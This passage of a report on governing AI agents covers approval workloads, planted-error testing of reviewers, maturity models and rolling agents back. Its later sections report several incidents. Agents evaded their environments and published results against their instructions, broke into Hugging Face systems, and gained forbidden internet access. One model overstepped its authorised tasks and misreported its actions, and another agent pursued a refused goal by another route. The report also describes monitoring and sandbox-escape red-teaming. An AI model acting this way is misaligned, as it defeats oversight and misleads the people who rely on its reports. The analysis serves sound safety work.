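The three figures measure different things. Some of Yan's participants may have been happy with an action that the task didn't call for, and 30 of the 34 who reviewed each action individually let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68% of the actions they should have blocked. The prompts they saw also described each action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount, and more than a third of the actions should have been blocked. Catching one bad action among dozens of good ones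 is harder. Even in the easiest of these settings, people approved about a third of the actions they should have blocked.

### When there is more work than reviewers can read

Approval also has to keep up with what agents produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

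By April 2026, each active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Because the company had also grown, total volume was 3.1 times as high. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as much to review.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
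| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Approvals without comment and automated review accounted for most of the extra work.

Surprisingly, the study found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Automated review may have caught what people no longer did, or much of the human review may never have caught many problems. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. The merge rate would also hold steady if reviewers had stopped objecting. The results are reassuring, but they can't show that the lost reviews were unnecessary.

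People may also grow more lenient specifically towards agents. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues traced 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviewing period to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. The approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit is the best explanation, but they didn't directly measure the quality of the agents' code, which may have improved enough to deserve more approvals.

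Other projects have maintained human review better. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in the public AI projects of 224 organisations, about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use still had a human reviewer other than the author. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it.

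Automated review creates some extra work. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers checked whether AI tools' comments on code were valid. The results did not support the idea that AI review solves the problem of having too much code to review, though teams with the most code to review may be the most likely to adopt these tools.

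The retailer can calculate the approvers' workload before it expands. At 40,000 proposals a month, or 2,000 each working day, four full-time approvers would have just under a minute for each proposal, but a proper check takes two minutes. If the retailer hires nobody and still requires a person to approve everything, the approvers will read less of each proposal to keep up.

### Giving people fewer and larger decisions

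According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the only alternative to constant prompts in commercial agents is often an automatic reviewer that users can barely control. A company that runs its own agent can divide the work differently. The experiments suggest that automatic checks should handle routine actions and people should review the decisions where their knowledge matters.

Suppose a carrier loses a lorry with 200 parcels, most of them worth more than 50 dollars. Under the current rules, staff would get 200 nearly identical approval requests. The agent could instead propose a single plan to refund every customer on the carrier's list what they paid, to the card they used. The approver would check where the list came from, look at the total and ask about anything odd, such as the six customers who have already had a replacement. That would take perhaps 20 minutes instead of nearly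 seven hours.

An agent can carry out an approved plan incorrectly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a single step, such as a wrong account number. The payment system therefore has to compare each of the 200 refunds with the approved list and hold any that differ. The 39% rejection rate doesn't prove that people review plans well, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the rejected plans were bad or how many bad plans were approved. Users may reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds. Having people review plans is promising, but nobody has yet run the 1,053-tester experiment on plans.

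Approval matters most for actions that nobody can undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests logging low-risk steps and checking them afterwards, while requiring a preview or explicit approval for high-impact ones. It also recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and reversible deletions, which leaves fewer irreversible actions to approve. Irreversible actions may already be rare. In Anthropic's February sample, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible, although Claude judged this from limited context and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering.

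The retailer's irreversible actions are mostly replies. Staff still approve each reply that the agent writes in its own words, but the team can reduce the number of these replies by using fixed messages for common cases, as it already does for small refunds. Because of what happened to Yan's participants, the team also settles more questions in advance and keeps "Ask a member of staff" as the rule only where the answer depends on the case.

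### What the approver sees and what a refusal does

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that a prompt that says only "Allow this action?" leaves the user more or less guessing. Showing everything doesn't work well either. In user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors in a long list of the agent's steps. For a refund, the approver needs to see what the customer paid next to what the agent proposes, the name on the order next to the name on the card, and whatever the automatic checks could not confirm. If the screen had shown the two amounts together, the approvers would have seen a 30-dollar refund for a 20-dollar shirt.

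A refusal also has to stop the agent from pursuing the same goal another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes an interviewee who refused several requests, after which the agent continued by a different route. The user couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit. If the retailer's staff refuse a 120-dollar refund, the agent might offer a 45-dollar voucher on the same order instead. The payment system should block any further compensation on that order until a member of staff reopens it.

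### Planting errors to measure the approvers

The retailer can't learn from these changes, or from a count of refusals, how many mistakes its own approvers catch. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends tracking how long approvals take and how often staff edit or reject a proposal, and testing reviewers with deliberately wrong proposals. Software keeps the planted actions from taking effect, even if a reviewer approves them. If reviewers approve everything as a formality, the agent in practice has more authority than the company's policy allows.

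The retailer handles about 3,000 refunds of 50 dollars or more each month. It adds 60 planted errors, which take staff about two hours to check. It keeps them to only 2% of what approvers see because people who expect a planted error in every batch will look harder than usual. The retailer tells staff that the tests exist, shows them each miss straight away and doesn't use the results to discipline anyone. Approvers who feared discipline might protect themselves by refusing anything unusual.

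| Planted error | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Refund to the wrong person | 20 | 19 |
| Refund that ignores a discount | 20 | 8 |
| Refund under an expired policy | 20 | 18 |
| Total | 60 | 45 |

The approvers caught 75% of the 60 planted errors. With so few tests, the true share could plausibly be from about 63% to 84%, and the retailer uses the lower figure when it calculates how many serious errors might be missing from its record. The second row matters more than the total. Staff are good at noticing wrong names but struggle to work out discounts, even with the amount paid in front of them, because many orders contain several items. The team therefore extends its automatic check, which already compares small refunds with what the customer paid, to these larger ones. Approvers remain responsible for checking names, and the team plants another 60 errors the following month.

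## Whether mature practice brings better results

By planting errors, the retailer can learn within a month or two whether a change to the approval screen helped. It can't find out as easily whether raising its governance from level 200 to level 300 on Microsoft's scale would prevent bad refunds. That step involves many practices and may take a year, and the retailer can't observe what would have happened if it had stayed at level 200. It therefore has to rely on evidence from other organisations.

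### What a maturity model has to show

Two assessors who look at the same organisation should give it the same level. If they don't, the organisation can't tell whether it has improved, and researchers can't compare levels with results. Naik and colleagues cite a 2005 procedure in which developers test a maturity model's validity and reliability before anyone uses it. Judges applying Naik and colleagues' own levels for agents usually gave the same level when they saw the same evidence twice, but often gave a different one when the evidence changed.

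The levels should also be ordered so that each prepares for the next. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) puts shared access controls and logging at level 2, and at level 4 adds a central system that sets priorities and coordinates agents across workflows. A hospital could need excellent access controls without wanting the central system, so it is unclear why that system should count as a higher level of the same practice.

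Most importantly, the practices that define higher levels should themselves improve results, not just be common in teams that are already good. A support department with an experienced manager will probably keep a tidy register of agents and also send few refunds to the wrong person, but another department that copied only the register might gain nothing.

Approval from experts is a weaker test. Naik and colleagues describe CLEAR, a scoring system for agents. Its combined score had a correlation of 0.83 with 15 company specialists' judgments of how ready the agents were for deployment, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. The score evidently captures what specialists look for, but they may be looking for the wrong things. Some maturity models have not had even this much testing. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), which sets out six levels for governing who or what may make a decision,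 says that it isn't an empirically validated instrument and that the levels are expected to be refined once companies have used them.

### Reading maturity from a project's files

The best available test concerns programming agents. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the ASE 2026 software engineering conference, looks at what teams stored alongside their code. Many teams keep written instructions for AI tools in the project's repository, the shared store of its code and history. For example, a file might tell the agent to run the tests before proposing a change. These files are dated and software can find them, so the study used them instead of questionnaires asking teams how mature they were.

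Denisov-Blanch and colleagues developed the RAMP (Repository AI Maturity Profile) model on 441 private repositories from 27 organisations. A single file is enough for a repository to earn a level.

| RAMP level | What the team has committed | Company repositories |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Unconfigured | Nothing for AI tools | 294 |
| 2, Grounded Prompting | Rules, settings, design documents or coding standards | 109 |
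| 3, Agent-Augmented | Named agents, reusable commands or how-to guides | 38 |
| 4, Orchestration | Workflows in which several agents pass work on, or logs of agents' runs | 0 |

To test the software's labels, three people sorted 195 files from 35 other repositories without seeing those labels. The software's label matched the human one for 82% of the 175 files with a usable human label. The two sets of labels led to the same level for 34 of the 35 repositories, since some errors don't affect the level. A repository with ten command files, for example, stays at level 3 even if the software misreads two of them. With only 35 repositories, the true rate of agreement on levels could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, which is still good for a maturity model. But the three people judged what kind of file each one was, not whether the team worked well, and a rules file puts a repository at level 2 even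 if everyone ignores it.

The evidence for the order of the levels is weaker. Of the 38 repositories at level 3, 34 also had level 2 files, as a cumulative scale requires. No company repository reached level 4, so these data can't confirm its place. The pattern also shows only what teams usually add first, not whether the earlier additions help with the later ones.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues then traced the history of 196 repositories over about 14 months. About 83% added files at only one level, and 15% went from level 2 to level 3. Teams never modified 73.8% of the files after committing them, although some files were probably too new to need changes. No repository moved down, partly because a repository keeps its level until somebody deletes the files. By the same logic, the retailer would keep its full score for an evaluation set that nobody had changed since launch.

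### What happened after projects adopted agents

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues next asked whether the levels were associated with better results. They used a separate sample of open-source projects from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. They could classify 509 projects, all of which had adopted programming agents. Of these, 236 had no committed configuration and 273 had some.

The study estimated an agent's effect by comparing each project's change after adoption with the change in similar projects over the same months. Suppose an adopter's code becomes 60% more complex while code in similar projects becomes 5% more complex. Dividing 1.60 by 1.05 gives 1.52, so the method attributes a rise of about 52% to the agent. This keeps lasting differences between projects, such as one having been more complex from the start, from affecting the estimate. The study made separate estimates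 for projects with and without configuration.

The main comparison covers only the 396 projects for which an agent was the first AI tool. The other 113 had already used AI tools built into code editors, and such projects respond differently to agents. All but 22 of the 113 also had configuration, so including the 113 would confuse the effect of configuration with the effect of earlier experience. The 22 without configuration were too few for a separate estimate.

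| Change after adopting an agent | No configuration (214 projects) | Some configuration (182 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +38% | +28% |
| Lines of code added | +48% | +69% |
| Cognitive complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Warnings from code analysis | +24% | +14% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +15% | +14% |

Agents sped up projects both with and without configuration, but cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose about twice as much in the projects without it. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues combined all 509 projects, the gap in complexity shrank, with increases of 54% without configuration and 36% with it. The gap in warnings nearly disappeared, at 23% against 20%.

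The combined sample gives only mixed support for moving to higher levels. Complexity did not clearly rise at levels 3 and 4, but these levels contained just 63 projects. The share of duplicated code rose by 31% at level 4, perhaps because projects at that level use agents more.

### What else could explain the gap

The order of events seriously weakens the case for crediting the configuration. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues assigned levels at the end of the study period. Only 3.8% of the configured projects in the main comparison, or about seven, had committed an instruction file before the month in which they adopted an agent. The rest did so that month or later.

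Denisov-Blanch and colleagues think this makes their estimate too low, because some teams will have written rules in response to bad code. The estimate could also be too high if success leads teams to configure their agents. A team whose agent works well has more reason to invest in it, and a disappointed team may never write instructions.

The typical configured project was also more popular, with 174 GitHub stars compared with 55 for the typical unconfigured one, and had more than four times as many proposed changes. Comparing each project with its own past removes differences that were already affecting its code, but not differences in how teams react to an agent. For example, a team with strict reviewers might write down its rules and also send back the agent's tangled code. Its strictness towards agents would only take effect once the agent arrived, so the benefit would look like an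 effect of the written rules. The configured teams may also have used better models, but the researchers couldn't observe which models teams used.

The difference between the groups could also be due to chance. The published significance tests compare each group's rise in complexity with zero, not with the other group's rise. On the logarithmic scale of the analysis, the rises are 0.423 and 0.236, with standard errors of 0.118 and 0.077. The difference is 0.187, with a standard error of √(0.118² + 0.077²), or 0.141, if the estimates are independent. If the groups did not differ, a gap at least this large would still occur almost one time in five. This calculation is rough because both groups share the same comparison projects, but it suggests that "twice as much" is too confident.

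Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call their findings hypothesis-generating, but still advise teams to commit a rules file and coding standards when they introduce an agent. This is reasonable because a few pages of instructions take little effort to write and could help. The same evidence would not justify a year-long programme to raise a whole company by one maturity level.

Simpler comparisons can be much more misleading. Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* reports a GitHub finding that new projects with a setup file for agents had roughly eight times as many commits as those without. In the RAMP study, which compared projects with their own past, commits rose slightly less in the configured group. The samples differ, but people who set up an agent on the first day probably also plan to write a lot of code.

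### Why a simulation can't validate a model

*Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (Acharya, 2026) makes much stronger claims for the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model. The model has five levels across 12 areas of governance and draws on a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST and an international standard for managing AI. The paper also names five forms of agent sprawl: duplicate agents, agents that nobody has approved, agents whose owners have left, permissions that keep growing, and chains of delegation that nobody monitors. The retailer has already had two of these, in its duplicate invoice agents and the discount agent whose builder left.

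Acharya tested the model with 750 simulation runs, covering five business scenarios at each of the five levels. Simulated companies at levels 4 and 5 had 96.4% fewer risk incidents than those at level 1, and their agents completed 32.6% more tasks effectively. All the differences between levels were statistically significant.

A simulation needs rules for what each level does, and its results follow from those rules. Suppose a programmer simulates companies that build ten agents a month. A level 1 company registers two of them, a level 5 company registers nine, and every unregistered agent is equally likely to cause an incident. The level 5 company will have about 87.5% fewer incidents, because it leaves one agent unregistered each month instead of eight. Even a simulation with more elaborate rules leaves open whether registers prevent incidents in real companies.

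Statistical significance doesn't help here, because it indicates that a difference is unlikely to be random variation between runs, and a programmer can reduce the effect of that variation by running the simulation more times. Acharya also reports that the differences between levels were more than twice the typical spread within a level. Real companies at the same level vary because of staff, customers and luck, but a simulation includes only as much of this variation as somebody puts in.

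Simulation would be more useful if researchers first measured how often registered and unregistered agents cause trouble, then used the simulation to predict incidents at companies whose data it had not used. Telukunta and colleagues used public records of real systems, which they present as an advance on testing by simulation alone. But every deployment they scored fell into the lowest band, so they could not compare results between levels.

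### From maturity levels to single practices

Older maturity models have more evidence behind them. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues summarise research that linked higher levels of the Capability Maturity Model to fewer defects, better adherence to schedules and more successful projects. One of the reports they cite, from 1994, came from the Software Engineering Institute, which developed the model. Firms needed years to move up a level, and their staff, tools and customers would also change in that time. A firm that found the programme useless might have dropped out before anyone measured its defects. The link may well be real, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the levels.

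DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme at Google Cloud, has instead studied particular practices for over a decade. According to Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, DORA found that practices such as merging code changes frequently and monitoring live systems predict a team's performance better than its choice of tools does. DORA used to sort teams into low, medium, high and elite performers. RedMonk (2025) reports that in 2025 DORA replaced these tiers with seven profiles, such as "The Legacy Bottleneck", based on eight measures that include speed, stability, friction and burnout. A team can be fast and exhausted at the same time, and a single scale does little to help it decide what to fix.

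The main conclusion of *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) is that AI magnifies both the strengths of good organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. The report draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of interviews and similar material. Nathen Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, adds that AI increases the amount of software teams deliver but often makes delivery less stable. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the gains from heavier use of AI were definite but "not a huge improvement".

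DORA also identified seven conditions that increase the benefits. *AI支援開発で「伸びるチーム」「崩れるチーム」を分ける7つの能力、Googleが分析* (2026), from the Japanese technology site @IT, lists them as a clear policy on AI, good internal data, AI tools that can reach that data, strong version control, small changes, attention to users and a good internal platform. The retailer could work on any of these separately. Two of them, keeping old versions ready to restore and changing one thing at a time, apply directly to its refund agent.

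The "amplifier" idea is plausible, but skilled people may both write clear policies and get more out of AI. A survey would then show a correlation between clear policies and better results whether or not the policies help. Respondents also report both their practices and their results, so someone who is happy at work may rate both generously.

Other surveys have the same weakness. IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian* reports that in Atlassian's 2026 survey, 41% of developers whose organisation had a clear and active AI strategy said their work involved noticeably less friction than before AI, compared with 22% of those who described an inconsistent or poorly communicated strategy. Atlassian warns readers not to treat this as proof of cause. Perforce (2026), which sells software development tools, was less careful and announced that mature practices "Lead to AI Success". In its survey of 820 people,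 72% of organisations with highly mature practices had built AI into their development work, compared with 18% of those with immature ones. These figures measure how much the organisations use AI, and many of them could be using it badly.

Usage data avoid the problem of self-reporting but may not measure practices at all. CircleCI (2026), whose software builds and tests code automatically, reports that the busiest 5% of teams went from 6.8 to 13.4 automated runs a day within a year, while the median team increased its runs by only 4%. CircleCI attributes the gap to how well teams check and recover from changes. But it grouped the teams by their number of runs, so the figures show that gains were unequal without showing why.

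In a report on financial returns, whose main findings Google published in June 2026, DORA expects many organisations to become less productive at first, according to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026). People need time to learn, they have more generated code to check, and testing and approval become bottlenecks. A company that measures results too early could abandon a useful practice. It could also keep excusing a useless one as part of the initial dip, so it should decide in advance how long to wait.

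### Why adoption and earnings don't settle it

Company-level returns look less encouraging. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect of AI on earnings stayed at 37%. These figures don't support the claim that using more agents will soon raise profits.

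The 40% measures how widely companies use agents, not how mature their practices are. A company can scale agents without traces, owners or an off switch, and a company with excellent practices may decide that two agents are enough.

The earnings figure depends on managers' judgement of how much AI contributed to earnings, which also reflect prices, demand and wages. Many benefits of good practice are too small to appear in it. The retailer's shirt overpayments came to 380 dollars, and preventing a letter from going to the wrong customer leaves no entry in the accounts. Some companies may also have spent their gains on the agents. Even if the 37% had doubled, nobody could attribute the increase to mature practice without knowing which companies had it and how they would have done without it.

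### A study that could settle the question

A useful study would test one practice at a time. Suppose 40 teams, from several companies, agree to read 50 random traces a week and turn each failure into an evaluation task. The researchers randomly assign the teams to four groups of ten, with each group starting in a different quarter.

| Quarter | Teams that read traces | Teams still waiting |
|---|---|---|
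| 1 | None | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 30 | 10 |
| 5 | 40 | None |

Researchers can draw lots to decide when each team starts reading traces. Managers are more likely to agree to this because every team eventually starts, and the keenest teams can't all choose to go first. If a better model arrives in the third quarter, it reaches both the teams that have started and those still waiting, so the researchers won't mistake its effect for that of reading traces. They can also see whether a team gets worse before it gets better.

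Researchers can't rely on the errors that teams report, because a team that starts reading traces will find more errors even if its agent makes fewer. Outside reviewers should instead check the same number of random traces from every team, without knowing which teams have started reading their own.

If 4% of runs contain an error and the practice halves that, a simple comparison of two groups would need about 1,140 independent traces per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But traces from the same team resemble one another. If 1% of the variation lies between teams, 200 traces from one team provide only about as much information as 67 independent ones, so the study would need 17 teams per group. It would have 20 per group in the third quarter. Reading 200 traces per team each quarter, for 40 teams over five quarters, would take 2,000 hours at three minutes a trace, or roughly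 a year's work for one person.

A large vendor or a group of companies could afford this study, but it would only work for common errors. If serious errors occur once in 2,000 runs, detecting a reduction by half takes about 94,000 traces in each group, even if all the traces are independent. To study errors that rare, the researchers would have to use near misses or planted errors.

Testing whether the levels are in the right order requires a different study design. A maturity model might place a shared definition of a serious error on one level and a rule that automatically blocks a release when such errors increase on the next. Researchers could randomly assign teams to adopt neither practice, only the definition, only the rule, or both. If the rule helps only the teams that also have the definition, the model is right to put the definition first. If the rule helps just as much alone, companies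 can start with whichever practice they need most.

The retailer's six teams are too few for either study. But three of them still don't store traces, and the retailer can't help all three at once, so it can draw lots to decide which goes first and have the same outside reader check samples of all three teams' work before and after. If other companies do the same and publish their results, researchers could eventually combine them.

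## When an agent should go back a stage

The retailer has gone back a stage once so far, when it closed the second country to the refund agent because staff there were correcting too many proposals. Now the supplier of the agent's model announces that it will withdraw the model in 30 days. The agent has been paying small refunds by itself for months, but its record comes from the old model. The team has to decide what the agent may do when it switches to the new model.

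### Why most ladders only go up

The ladders described so far offer little guidance on when to move an agent back a stage. Microsoft lists the steps from each level to the next, and the schemes that rank agents by autonomy describe what an agent may do once it reaches a level. Partial exceptions include AWS, which expects an alarm to trigger a return to the previous version, and Claude Code's auto mode, which returns approval decisions to the user after three blocked actions in a row.

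The older maturity models rated organisations, whose written processes and trained staff usually last from year to year, so a sudden drop in maturity was not the main concern. Companies also commission assessments to plan improvements or impress customers, and consultants paid to help a company reach a higher level have little reason to describe how it would move back down.

A team's rating will rarely fall if the scale measures what the team has set up, but it will fall often if the scale measures what the team has recently shown to work. In the study of instruction files, for example, no repository moved down.

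Going back a stage means giving the agent fewer users or less authority. Sometimes restoring the previous version is enough instead. If new instructions cause errors, the team can bring back the old ones without reducing the agent's authority. This doesn't work when the cause lies outside the agent. If a customer has found a message that produces undeserved refunds, the message may work on the previous version too.

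### Events that weaken a record

The retailer lists the events that would make it doubt the agent's record, and decides beforehand how to respond to each.

| Event | What to test again | What to suspend meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The whole evaluation set, hostile messages, then a sample of live work | All payments without approval by the new version |
| New instructions | All regression tasks, plus new tasks for whatever changed | Payments without approval in the classes that the change affects |
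| New tool | Tasks in which the tool works, fails or returns hostile text; stopping and undoing | Unapproved actions with the tool, and unapproved payments in runs that use it |
| New users | Tasks from the new group | Payments without approval for that group only |
| Incident | The failure itself, as a task; old traces with the same cause | The class where it happened and any class that shares the cause |
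| Silent change by the provider | The same as for a new model | The same as for a new model, as soon as anyone notices |

The suspension should be as narrow as the team's knowledge of the cause allows. If the refund agent pays twice for one lost parcel because the carrier's system sent the same notice twice, the team can suspend refunds for lost parcels and let the agent keep refunding returned clothes. If nobody knows why it paid twice, all small refunds need approval until someone finds the cause.

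A new tool can make an agent's record weaker evidence that its existing actions are safe. Suppose the refund agent gets a tool that reads carriers' tracking pages. The tool moves no money, but outsiders write those pages and could plant instructions in them. The agent built its clean record of small refunds in runs where it hadn't read such pages. Naik and colleagues propose a rule for such cases in the next version of their grading scheme. Once an agent has read untrusted content, its consequential actions would need approval or have to come from a list fixed before it read the content. The rule would reduce the agent's authority only for that run.

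Silent changes are the hardest to act on because the team has to notice them first. A team can request a dated version of the model, but many services also accept a general name that may lead to different versions over time. In their study, Naik and colleagues requested their model judges by the short name "sonnet" and later found from the transcripts that one version of Claude had written 87 of the 90 main sets of answers and an older version the other three.

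The retailer therefore records the exact version that each run reports and runs each of 50 regression tasks five times every night. If the agent normally passes about 245 of these 250 trials, a night with 230 passes is very unlikely to be due to chance. The next morning, the team goes back to requiring approval for small refunds and asks the provider what changed. It also reviews refunds from the days before the drop, since the change may have happened before the first bad result.

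### A grade that lapses with every release

AgentStripes, the scheme from Naik and colleagues, has the strictest rule on how long evidence lasts. Any new release, even one that only corrects a spelling mistake, ends the old grade. If the provider changes the model behind an unchanged release, ratings that rest on runs with the old model lapse too. After twelve months, an assessor has to repeat the assessment before anyone relies on it again.

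The scheme covers 40 capabilities, such as keeping runs within limits or protecting passwords. Assessors rate each capability from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). They grade the evidence separately, and that grade sets how much of the rating counts: 50% for documentation, 70% for code or configuration, 85% for the developer's own runs, 95% for a published test that anyone can repeat, and 100% for tests by an outside assessor or an independent party.

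For example, if the retailer's approval rule is adequate (2 out of 3) and the evidence is in the code, it scores 2/3 × 0.70, or 0.47. A strong rule that exists only in a manual scores 3/3 × 0.50, or 0.50. The scheme averages these scores, and capabilities where a weakness could do more harm count up to three times as much as the others. It then multiplies the average by 100 and gives one stripe for every 12.5 points, up to seven.

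Any of three gates can keep an agent at a lower stage, even if its score is high. The basics gate requires a documented purpose, instructions for running the agent, protected passwords and clear descriptions of the agent's tools. The safety gate requires at least adequate ratings for the capabilities whose failure would do the most harm. The demonstration gate requires that somebody has shown the safety behaviours in actual runs.

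| Stripes | Name of the level | Main requirement besides the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not demonstrated | None |
| 1 | Assessable | The basics are in place |
| 2 | Safeguarded as built | Every safety capability is at least adequate |
| 3 and 4 | Demonstrated | The developer's runs show the safety behaviours |
| 5 and 6 | Reproducible | A repeatable public test or an outside assessor's test shows them |
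| 7 | Independently tested | A party independent of developer and assessor shows them |

Because of the gates, an agent can lose stripes when its model changes. Suppose the refund agent scores 55 points, enough for four stripes, and the retailer's own runs show all the safety behaviours. Those runs no longer count once the model changes. If the code is the only evidence left, the agent can hold at most two stripes until the team repeats the runs.

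The requirements for those runs are a useful checklist for any team that is retesting an agent. The agent must run every scenario at least five times and pass each time. To show that it keeps outside text apart from instructions, it must resist at least 20 hidden attacks that the developer has not seen. To show that it reports failures, it must handle at least ten broken or delayed tool results and tell the user what it did and did not do. Every tool with real consequences must appear in at least one scenario.

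### What the trial on 30 repositories found

Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 public agent projects on GitHub. Language models graded the projects from selected code and documentation, and nobody ran the agents for the grading. The demonstration gate therefore limited every project to at most two stripes, however good it was. Of the 18 projects that received a definite level, 17 got one stripe and one got two.

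The remaining 12 stayed undecided because a file or passage the judges needed did not fit into the selection they received, which was limited to 90,000 characters. The scheme reports such results as a range, for example "0 to 1", so that a gap in the assessment doesn't look like a fault in the agent.

A second panel of judges who read the same selections assigned the same level in 27 of 30 cases. Naik and colleagues also compared panels that had mostly read different selections for 22 projects, and only 11 levels matched, which is no better than chance. A retailer that suspends an agent's authority whenever its grade falls might therefore be reacting to which files the assessor happened to open.

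The levels also depend heavily on where the gates are set. Relaxing the safety gate by one point would change 13 of the 30 levels, while varying the weights and the credit for evidence changed at most one. Naik and colleagues set the gates by their own judgement and revised the rules after seeing results from the same 30 projects. All the judges in the reported results were models from one family.

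The scheme has not yet been validated, so nobody knows whether agents with more stripes fail less often. Naik and colleagues advise against using a level to accept an agent for deployment or to predict incidents. They propose a study that would test, among other things, whether agents held back by the safety gate break more rules under attack than agents that have similar scores but pass the gate.

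The rule that evidence lapses doesn't depend on any of this, because it follows from what a test can show. But an agent need not lose its authority as soon as the evidence lapses. The team still has to judge how much a change could matter. For example, correcting a spelling mistake in a help page is a poor reason to bring back 350 approvals a day.

### OpenAI's pause and return in spring and summer 2026

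The best-documented returns to an earlier stage in this report come from companies that develop models. Their systems are more capable than a refund agent, and some of the work they paused was training. But they faced the same decisions about what to stop, what to change and how much to restart.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company had opened to limited, monitored internal use. Earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of their isolated environment, but this one often looked for a way around them. In one case, it published results on a public site although its instructions allowed only an internal channel. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour, and the company paused access.

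OpenAI made four changes before it let anyone use the model again. It turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model, which had been forgetting instructions during long runs, to remember them. It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, because steps that each look harmless may add up to something nobody would approve. It also gave users a better view of what the model had done.

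OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The company restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

This is a good order of work to follow, though the evidence for it is thin. OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed or how many actions the monitor missed, and a replayed run may go differently from the original. The model also returned only to limited use, under closer monitoring than before, a step that a team skips if it restores full authority the same day it fixes a problem.

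### Two more pauses at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI agents also broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. On 18 August, Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that OpenAI had announced new security rules. OpenAI kept many workloads paused until they had moved to environments that met the new requirements, and it moved safety and alignment work first. A retailer could likewise bring back the tests that show whether the agent is safe before it brings back payments.

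The next pause began after an incident on 20 September, when a model in training got limited internet access it was not supposed to have. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run did not stop until about two and a half hours later. The retailer requires all runs to stop within five minutes, so it would have failed its own rehearsal with such a delay, even though the alert came quickly.

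OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. The company fixed these flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed work on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, but without internet access for the models, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

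Resuming work after attacking one's own repairs to test them is much better than resuming on a set date. But OpenAI designed the attack, judged the result and decided when to resume. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that neither organisation had verified the fixes.

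### A release that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI also decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming agent Codex in October. According to Mint, this was a different model from the one in the 20 September incident. In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond its authorized task without asking, and it did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

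The new model had improved in another respect: it was less likely to slacken when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within what the user has authorised. A team that judges a new version only by how many tasks it completes could therefore replace a reliable agent with one that completes more but oversteps more often. The evaluation set needs separate scores for task completion and overstepping.

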